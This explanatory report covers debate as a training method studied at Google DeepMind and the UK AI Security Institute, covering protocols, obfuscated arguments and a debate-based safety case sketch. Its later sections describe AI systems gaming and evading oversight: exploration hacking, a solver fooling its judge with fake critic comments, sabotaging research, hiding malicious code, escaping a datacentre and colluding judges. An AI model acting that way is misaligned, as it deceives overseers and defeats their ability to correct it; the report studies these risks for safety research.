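# Debate research at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

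## The two teams, Geoffrey Irving's move, and how debate works

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that a judge who cannot assess the whole answer can still assess the argument, because the opposing system earns its reward by pointing out errors.

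A team at Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute have both worked on debate, and a few authors link the two teams. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with two colleagues in 2018, left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023. He kept writing papers about debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of DeepMind.

### The DeepMind team and the institute

The DeepMind team, Amplified Oversight, is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah leads and which works on existential risk from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe Amplified Oversight's aim as enabling "weak overseers to provide good incentives to strong AI systems during training". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment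 at Google DeepMind*, set a stricter standard that in any single situation, supervision should be as close as possible to what a human would provide if they understood every reason behind the system's output, even when the system is far beyond human ability.

Most of the field calls this scalable oversight. DeepMind's researchers avoid the word "scalable" because it suggests handling many situations, which is a matter for monitoring. By July 2026 the team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments but had not yet published them, so outsiders have to judge the recent research largely by its theory.

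The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Around the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November, the government made it a longer-term body called the AI Safety Institute. Its first major project was evaluating frontier models, including testing them before their release, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by its chair (Hogarth, 2024). On 14 February 2025 Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. He thought the new name better fitted its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute kept the abbreviation AISI and now has more than 100 technical staff.

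The UK AI Security Institute does not build frontier models, so debate, a method for training them, is not an obvious subject for it to research. Its interest in debate seems to owe a good deal to Geoffrey Irving's appointment.

### Irving's move

Hogarth announced on 5 February 2024 that Irving would join the institute as Research Director, and called him "best known for debate". Irving had written the 2018 debate proposal at OpenAI with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. He had also previously co-led a theorem-proving team at Google Brain, led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, and headed the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

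Irving still had debate in mind at DeepMind. DeepMind's May 2022 hiring notice describes two subteams. The Alignment Team ran many small projects to generate approaches, and Scalable Alignment tried the most promising ones on the strongest models available. The notice gives debate as one example of a looser plan in which AI systems critique themselves and humans use the critiques to supervise them.

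Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024, with family travel and some mathematics in between. He later became its Chief Scientist.

Irving explained the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He wrote that safety research was too slow to keep up with AI, and that every technical approach still had milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it. He believed governments had a key role in coordinating safer choices, and that people who could do technical work close to policy were scarcer than safety researchers in companies. A more personal reason was that safety work at a lab also speeds up AI. He often thought this trade-off was worth making, but found it uncomfortable to live with day to day.

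In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving recalled seeing the move as setting technical safety work aside to advise on policy, because he assumed that the work he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. "This was a bad take!" he wrote. Research that needs full-scale training runs or full access to a frontier model's internals is easier in a company, but people there easily come to treat that research as the important kind. The theoretical debate papers need neither because they are mathematics, so it makes little difference where their co-authors work. Irving left the institute in 2026 to start a nonprofit.

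### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks as the winner whoever gave the most true, useful information. After training, the system can answer questions directly, without a debate. If human time is limited, another model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the training debates.

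*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first appeared June 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it, because having an expert review every such change during training would be slow.

1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input.
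2. The coder traces the function through on that input to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library of ready-made code, and claims that the library does not behave as the coder says.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the version in production differs from the one in the documentation.

A human can check the version quickly, and the reward depends on the result. The judge has not read the change and may not understand most of it. But a strong reviewer attacks the weakest point it can find, so if that point holds up, the judge has some reason to trust the rest. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments about a question as a huge tree. A debate follows one path down the tree, and that path is evidence about the whole tree only if both sides chose their moves well.

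Their example is a debate over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska with some confidence, so the debate has to run until one side sees nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater who abandons an answer, for example if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, loses. This rule pushes each system in training to open with its best answer.

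All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test in each setting. In their first, small test, two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true label while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the one arguing for the true label won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The gain was large, but the rules prevented debaters from showing false pixels, whereas a debater who uses words can say anything. Irving and colleagues also worried that human judges might keep their initial beliefs, however good the rebuttal.

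### What the 2018 theorem proves

The formal result in the 2018 paper replaces the human with an idealised judge, a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system gives it a proposed solution to check, it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once someone has found them, as with a filled-in sudoku. With polynomially many rounds of rebuttal between optimal debaters, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it had to run for an astronomically long time.

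Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can check a hard claim. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion. To check her total directly, the judge would have to go through the whole range. Instead, Alice must also give the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice's total was false and Bob picked a false half-count every time, her claim about that last number is false too.

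That proviso is the weak point, because Bob has to know the true counts to pick correctly. The theorem allows this by putting no limit on an optimal player's computation. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes the original framework as assuming an honest side that can simulate an exponential number of steps. No real system can do this. Shah and colleagues argued in 2024 that an optimal AI's ability to refute a lie doesn't matter if the systems people actually train can't refute it.

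### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting game is an example of recursive debate, in which a debater splits a claim into subclaims, the two sides pursue only one of them, and they repeat this until a human can judge what remains. Researchers learned how it fails by having people play it. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 with humans in every role. Irving was one of the main researchers. They used short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The target was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

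Free-form argument did not work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered away from their weak points, so the team introduced recursion to force the dispute down to one narrow claim. Dishonest debaters then hid behind vague wording, and the team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent that cannot confer with each other. The team then ran into a problem they could not fix.

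Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find, even if both know there is one.

Factoring gives the clearest example. Take a very large number that is the product of two random primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number is composite without finding its factors. Nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to find them in reasonable time, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Both she and Bob can run the test, so both know she is wrong. But Bob has to name an interval that does contain a factor, then a smaller interval inside it, and so on. Choosing correctly every time would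 mean factoring the number, so he eventually has to guess. The judge divides the number by the candidate Bob ends up with, finds that it is not a factor, and gives Alice the win.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would be a real problem, since Bob might persuade the judge that factoring is far harder than testing, so his failure to find the flaw means little. They worried more about the physics debates because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but only about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough false premises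 that the wrong answer follows easily.

Honest arguments could look much like dishonest ones. The partial argument trees for correct answers already had around 30 steps with less than half of each tree written out, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every checked step is sound, while the other side insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge rejected all such arguments, they would reject true ones too.

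This evidence is qualitative and comes from a small group who were revising the rules as they went. It still led Barnes and Christiano to give up their earlier hope that debaters could show an enormous argument was sound by examining a few parts of it. They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. Debaters who could check that many steps might as well write out their proofs in full.

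*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) illustrates the problem with a code change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The change is probably full of bugs, and whoever wrote it likely couldn't say where. The paper's protocol tries to deal with such cases by having the opponent give probabilities for the subclaims, so that it no longer has to choose one to attack. In June 2026, a year after publishing the paper, Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

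## The debate protocols written jointly with DeepMind

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted rules under which an honest debater can win without an impossible amount of computing. Their first protocol, doubly-efficient debate, dates from November 2023, when all three worked at DeepMind. It requires debaters to write out their whole argument. Prover-estimator debate, from June 2025, aims to remove that requirement. It was the first of these papers written jointly by researchers at DeepMind and the institute.

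### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use the drafting of legal contracts as their example. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right. The researchers want a human to be able to score a contract of any length after reading a few sentences.

In the simplest version of their protocol, Alice writes out every step of the reasoning behind her answer. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by working through the text. An honest debater does only a little more work than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning gets.

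People disagree, so in a second version Alice predicts what human raters would say. In the paper's example, she is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a rater would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version is efficient only if small shifts in human opinion don't change the conclusion much. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of every human answer moves by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K squared, and for a fixed K it is constant. That constant can be enormous. With the preprint's figures and K = 1, settling one objection takes about 20 million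 judgements. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, and the theorem is about how the number of judgements grows, so it can't be used to estimate how many a real debate would need. The three also had a computer check this theorem in the proof language Lean, with somewhat different constants, mainly because they wanted to learn the language.

The protocol's drawback is how much Alice has to write. Her argument must be complete enough that a person with plenty of time could check every line. For a software change, she would have to document how and why each piece of the code works and answer every plausible objection in advance. A very capable system might also reach correct answers for which no human-checkable text of manageable length exists. Recursive debate doesn't need such a text, but it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

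### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask Bob to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than pick out the false one as before. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob now wins.

A debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small opening payment if it matches her answer.
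2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. He can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what follows for the current claim. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she bet in the right direction, and loses it if she bet in the wrong one. A bet on "about right" pays nothing.
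5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. The stakes rise, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. He is penalized if his new probabilities don't fit his earlier ones, and at the end if they don't fit the human verdict.

Now suppose Alice's answer is false and she splits it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice picks one and bets that this estimate is too low. If a human checked that subclaim immediately, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. If she instead splits the subclaim into ten in the same way, each new piece has only a 1% chance of being false, so she can gain at most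 about 0.01 by betting that one is true. Hiding the flaw gains her nothing on average, and she has missed the opening reward because Bob knew that her answer was wrong.

### Stability, completeness and soundness

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen (UC Berkeley), Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun (both UT Austin) found and fixed it. The corrected version of July 2026 has the same title and lists them as authors. It gives Irving's affiliation as an organisation called Resolution and notes that he did the work at the institute.

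The error was in the definition of stability. In the corrected version, an argument is stable to degree ρ (rho) if changing each subclaim's probability by up to a given amount changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ times that amount. If a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance that each is false can make the conclusion certain to be false. If it depends on only a majority of nine subclaims being true, five would have to be false together, and ρ is 9/5, or 1.8.

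These are marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim by itself. The first version used conditional probabilities, which depend on how the earlier subclaims turned out. The two can differ a lot. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false, the tenth has a 10% marginal probability of being false, but its conditional probability is 100% when the first nine turn out true.

Completeness guarantees an honest prover a minimum average payoff. If Alice has a stable way to split the question and can answer every subclaim correctly, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful. Here d is the number of times the debate splits a claim.

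Soundness covers the dishonest prover. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can limit her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Answering falsely therefore lowers her average payoff.

Safety requires only soundness, which doesn't depend on arguments being stable. An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose, in which case the people training the system miss a correct answer, but a dishonest prover doesn't benefit from an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately designed the protocol this way because it can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

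This time the prover, Alice, is honest and all ten subclaims are true, but the designers have set ρ to 4, too low for an argument that needs every subclaim. Bob lies that the conclusion is false because exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely. His story is consistent, and his probability for each subclaim is off by only 10 points. After two splits, the human confirms a claim that Bob put at 99%, and Alice gains 0.01. Under completeness, she would have gained 1/64, or about 0.016. After five splits, she would get 0.00001 instead of about 0.00024. A prover who wants to win therefore needs arguments that don't depend on every subclaim being true. For software, that means enough tests that the code is probably right even if Bob doubts any single one.

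### What training would have to achieve

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that exposing a lie late in the debate makes up for everything the honest prover lost earlier. With ρ at 4 and five splits, the opening reward is 1/4,096 and the stake in the last round is 1. The difference in average reward between honest and dishonest provers is on the scale of the opening reward, so a trainer would need thousands of debates to get a useful signal.

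The paper also describes where training should end up, treating the debate as a Stackelberg game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. In every approximate equilibrium of this game, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε (epsilon) is an allowance for imperfection. Of the 5ε, 2ε covers questions for which Alice has no suitable argument, ε covers Bob's imperfect estimates, and 2ε covers training that stops short of equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee is 50%, the same as random guessing on yes-or-no questions. A guarantee of 95% needs ε = 0.01, and with the stakes above, training would have to bring each player within about 0.0000024 of the best available payoff.

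With ε at 0.1 and that version's own stability setting at 0.5, the first version's formulas made the stakes grow 80-fold each round and gave an accuracy guarantee of 60%. The correction made the stakes grow more slowly and slightly weakened the guarantee.

Bob's workload is the other weak spot. The proof's limit on his computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, because he has to keep track of every combination of true and false:

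| Subclaims per split | Factor in the bound on Bob's computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 5 | about 33,000 |
| 10 | about 1 billion |
| 20 | about 1 quintillion (10^18) |

Other terms, for the length of the question and the accuracy required, multiply this further. The first version had 2^(2q), or about a million for ten subclaims. This is an upper bound from the proof. Nobody has measured what a trained Bob would need, and it might be far less.

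The proof doesn't provide a way to find him, either. It builds Bob by repeated correction, adjusting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Every adjustment uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so nobody can run the procedure. The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists, but training has to find him. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover and estimator and found that, instead of settling into the predicted equilibrium, they fell into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. One set of experiments can't show that training will always fail, but we should expect this kind of failure if the proof's Bob is hard to learn. The paper's own advice is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

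Bob also has to know what Alice knows. In a forum discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Irving said that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a much stronger or very different model, she could choose arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

### Independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honest arguments with enough slack exist when each human judgement in the argument has enough independent evidence behind it. The protocol asks several questions that bear on the same point and takes the majority answer. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts.

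The stability construction depends on the pieces of evidence being independent, which nobody can confirm by asking the judge more questions of the same kind. Five studies that agree count for little more than one if they all used the same faulty dataset. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works through a case of this kind. Each piece of evidence has exactly the error rate that the theorem allows, but when one is wrong, they all are. Checking the pieces one at a time therefore doesn't reveal the shared error.

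This also complicates the claim that stability matters only for usefulness. The original argument is safe to debate whether or not it is stable. But once designers replace its questions with majority votes, the debate is about a slightly different question, and they need the evidence to be independent to know that it has the same answer as the original. The paper acknowledges this and leaves open how a judge could establish independence in general.

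### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who along with Christiano had named the obfuscated argument problem, praised the mathematics in the same forum discussion. But she didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading". She believed the title would change in the second version. It stayed the same, although the abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

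Irving agreed and said the institute hoped to run more experiments with human debaters and to build datasets that test for obfuscation, because later experiments had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted experiments that use well-trained judges and aim for very reliable answers, since beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin is a much lower standard.

Jacob Pfau, Irving's colleague at the institute, objected. He asked whether Barnes had already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the result could still be new to most people who knew about the problem, or whether she thought that proving a small enough Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, because soundness is easy to get by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the hard part is telling honest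 arguments of that kind from dishonest ones, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post.

Her objection is consistent with the theorems. In the factoring example, Alice's claim needs every interval to be free of factors, so a single error overturns it. Prover-estimator debate improves on the old rules by stopping a dishonest Alice from winning with such an argument, but in doing so it also rejects honest arguments with the same structure, including long proofs in which every step has to hold. According to the authors' summary, the paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice".

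Barnes saw two ways this could still turn out well. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable case. Or someone might design a protocol that detects when debaters would know where to look for a flaw. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even inside a long and fragile proof. Pfau agreed that studying the first possibility was a priority. He suggested a test in which debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the proof.

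### The theory papers of 2026

The collaboration continued into 2026 with *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. The paper had two authors from DeepMind (Brown-Cohen and Piliouras), two from the institute (Irving and Simon Marshall), and one each from the University of Haifa and Rutgers.

The judge needs to read very little. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation, or gate, in a computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result at that gate and the gate's two inputs. Pointing to one of m gates takes about log₂(m) bits, so the judge reads about log₂(m) + 3 bits in total, or about 43 for a computation with a trillion gates. For an input of a million bits, the paper says the judge reads around 20 bits, which is close to the minimum for any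 question whose answer depends on the whole input. For every problem in PSPACE, the large class from the 2018 theorem, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

However, this theorem again gives debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the bad gate and obfuscation can't arise. The paper lists debaters with realistic limits as an open problem. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard each human judgement is. The result appears to reduce the judge's work, but it doesn't make the debaters' task more feasible.

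*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on Barnes's objection. The three researchers who corrected the prover-estimator theorem wrote it with Brown-Cohen. DeepMind is still represented, but neither Irving nor anyone from the institute is a co-author.

Their protocol drops the probabilities and the bets. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a human judges the last claim.

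Suppose a claim stands if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support it, so picking one of the 66 at random finds such a paper about a quarter of the time. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single one that doesn't could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The paper's measure of sensitivity, which is mathematically equal to the corrected ρ, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

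An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of splits. At ρ = 4 and five splits, that is at least one debate in 1,024, so the protocol has to run thousands of times to catch a false answer reliably. A full search through five levels, with 99 subclaims per split, would cover about 9.5 billion subclaims at the lowest level.

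This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier one holds only on average across questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need a strategy tailored to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect that to make training more stable, but they report no training experiments.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which debaters can query but not inspect. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements. For an argument in which every subclaim must hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so humans do as much work as if they checked them all. This result extends a weakness Barnes had pointed to in one protocol to every protocol that relies on the same assumptions.

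A second debater may be unnecessary when a few wrong human judgements wouldn't change the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), three researchers at MIT, show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a single AI system can then prove its answer to a weak judge. They object that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. Their method requires a computation fixed in advance, while debaters can split a claim as they go, so the method doesn't replace debate in every case.

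Li and colleagues see two possible ways past their limit. One is to relax the black-box assumption, though they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as the classical proof methods would require. The other is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol does not use. This is close to Barnes's second hope, and nobody has yet turned it into a protocol.

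## The 2025 safety case sketch based on debate

In May 2025, a month before the prover-estimator paper appeared, four researchers at the institute, including Irving, worked out what a company could safely do with a debate protocol that succeeded. They presented this work in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Google DeepMind had already committed to producing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds.

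The system in the sketch is hypothetical, and much of the evidence for its safety doesn't exist. Buhl and colleagues listed each claim a developer would have to defend and left the evidence blank where they had none. Earlier sketches covered models too weak to cause serious harm and models that outside controls prevent from causing it. This one covers a model that could cause serious harm, and Buhl and colleagues argue that debate training has made it honest enough not to, where "honest" means only that its answers are correct.

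### An AI researcher in an offline datacentre

The imagined company does AI research with a system somewhat better at it than its human staff, and worries that the system might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another copy, the agent, does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question and let the agent use the datacentre freely for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, which would be enough to replace one or two weeks of human work. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

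The four main claims cover only the agent. The other copy needs its own safety argument because it might manipulate or blackmail the people it talks to. The developers would also have to show that the two copies can't secretly work together.

Buhl and colleagues chose this setting because they think it is a low-stakes context, in which a few wrong actions cannot cause unacceptable harm. They take the idea from Christiano, who multiplies the most harm one decision could do by the number of decisions the system makes before developers retrain it. If the result is small compared with everything at stake, developers can safely correct mistakes after they happen.

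The developer has to defend these claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training stops the error rate from drifting upwards while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

### Equilibrium and exploration hacking

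To defend the claim about equilibrium, a developer first needs a proof that models of realistic size can play at equilibrium. The prover-estimator theorem offers one, but its bound on the estimator's computation is enormous. The developer then watches for rewards to level off. A plateau shows only that training has stopped improving the models, which could still be far short of their best play.

Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training would find the best play. Algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games that are small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far too big to write out this way. Guan and Hou's later experiments, in which the debaters ended up using exploitative strategies, make this part of the case look even weaker.

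Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain well-rewarded behaviour in training so that training does not reinforce it. Suppose a debater can make an argument that would expose a certain kind of sabotage, but withholds it so that humans never hear it. The debater never earns the reward for making the argument, so training cannot reinforce it. The developer sees rewards level off, just as they would if the debaters had run out of ways to improve.

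The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. The sketch lists several possible ways to get one. Developers could sample many answers from a weaker model they trust and keep the best, to estimate how much improvement training should have found. Or they could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her, to see whether her reward drops. Buhl and colleagues expect developers will also need new methods for looking inside models. They like exploration guarantees because developers only have to measure whether the model is passing up reward, without having to define or detect scheming.

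"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" describes the lack of a known way to robustly guarantee that the debaters aren't holding back as "a major gap in our current sketch". The limit on errors applies only at equilibrium, so if the debaters are holding back, the developer has no limit on errors.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related but much easier test at DeepMind. One model solved maths problems and also played the critic of its own solutions, while a weaker model judged. In one version, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, sometimes writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode this, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as in training without the instruction. This is mildly reassuring, but the solver was following an instruction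 and had no plan to protect its behaviour from training, as a model engaged in exploration hacking would.

### Debate as a shortcut to M

Developers don't have correct answers to the questions that matter, so they can't check the claim about errors directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an ideal process they call M. M produces every possible argument and counterargument, follows each one to the end, and has a simulated human judge rule on every final claim. A single way of arguing that splits each claim into ten subclaims, six times over, would need a million verdicts, and M covers every way of arguing. Running M would be infeasible, but debate is meant to reach the same answer by following a single path.

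The developer then has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are true.

Obfuscated arguments could stop debate from matching M. M would find the flaw hidden in such an argument because it searches the whole argument, but the debaters might miss it. Buhl and colleagues left this problem to the prover-estimator protocol, which was then forthcoming and turned out to help only when arguments are stable. They had no evidence that the relevant questions have stable arguments, and they left that box blank too.

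M's answers could also be false. An experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running comes from hundreds of past cases, and may be impossible to express as a chain of subclaims. A debater might also use "robust" to mean "works on new data" in one subclaim and "resists attack" in the next. Both subclaims could be true while the conclusion is false, and a judge who sees only one of them wouldn't notice. Cross-examination would penalize the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

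Judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, but training can teach debaters to exploit systematic ones. The judge in most debates would also be an AI model imitating people, and it might misrepresent their views or even collude with the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### Drift and the errors that remain

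An agent may behave well in training and differently in use, because the tasks are unfamiliar or because it was only pretending. The developers therefore keep putting its answers and actions through debate and retrain it at regular intervals with the same reward. They also train a checker that debates the agent's finished paper several times, and they use the paper only if it passes every time. The evidence that the agent will keep behaving well in use is mostly that the developers retrain it often enough, update all its copies, and make sure it can't switch the training off.

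However, continued training helps only if the judge stays reliable. In the DeepMind maths experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained the solver without a critic. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers included comments written as if by the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with 77.3% from training on the correct answers.

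The stability matters more for the safety case than the small two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But the held-out problems were the same kind as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the agent's work changes.

The last claim is about how much damage the remaining errors could do. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error is a deliberate step towards harm. The agent could write a false paper, hide malicious code in what it sends out, or escape from the datacentre. They work through only the first of these. The developer estimates how many bad actions successful sabotage would require, and then how likely the agent is to take that many in one job.

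In an example with invented numbers, the agent takes 500 actions per job and gets 1% of them wrong, for an average of 5 errors. Sabotaging a job takes 20 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one job is less than one in three million. If the agent instead makes no errors in four jobs out of five and 25 in the fifth, its error rate is still 1%, but it can sabotage every fifth job.

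Errors could also add up across jobs. At 5 errors per job, four jobs are enough. Resetting the datacentre is supposed to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

A single model's errors are unlikely to be independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives two reasons to expect correlated errors in automated safety research: models that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, leaving the ones they miss. The calculation in the safety case therefore needs an estimate of how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

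In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give a version of the claim that adds up losses instead of counting bad actions. Over T decisions, the total loss is at most on the order of Lk√T + LεT, where L is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the number of decisions between retrainings and ε is the error rate at equilibrium. The first term grows more slowly than T, but the second grows in proportion to T, so even a low-stakes system could do unacceptable damage if it ran for long enough at a constant error rate.

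### High stakes, and the authors' verdict

The argument fails in a high-stakes context, where a single action could be catastrophic. Retraining the model after such an action would be too late, and a 1% error rate is far too high. The developer would need evidence before deployment that the model won't behave differently in use. Continued training was meant to make that evidence unnecessary.

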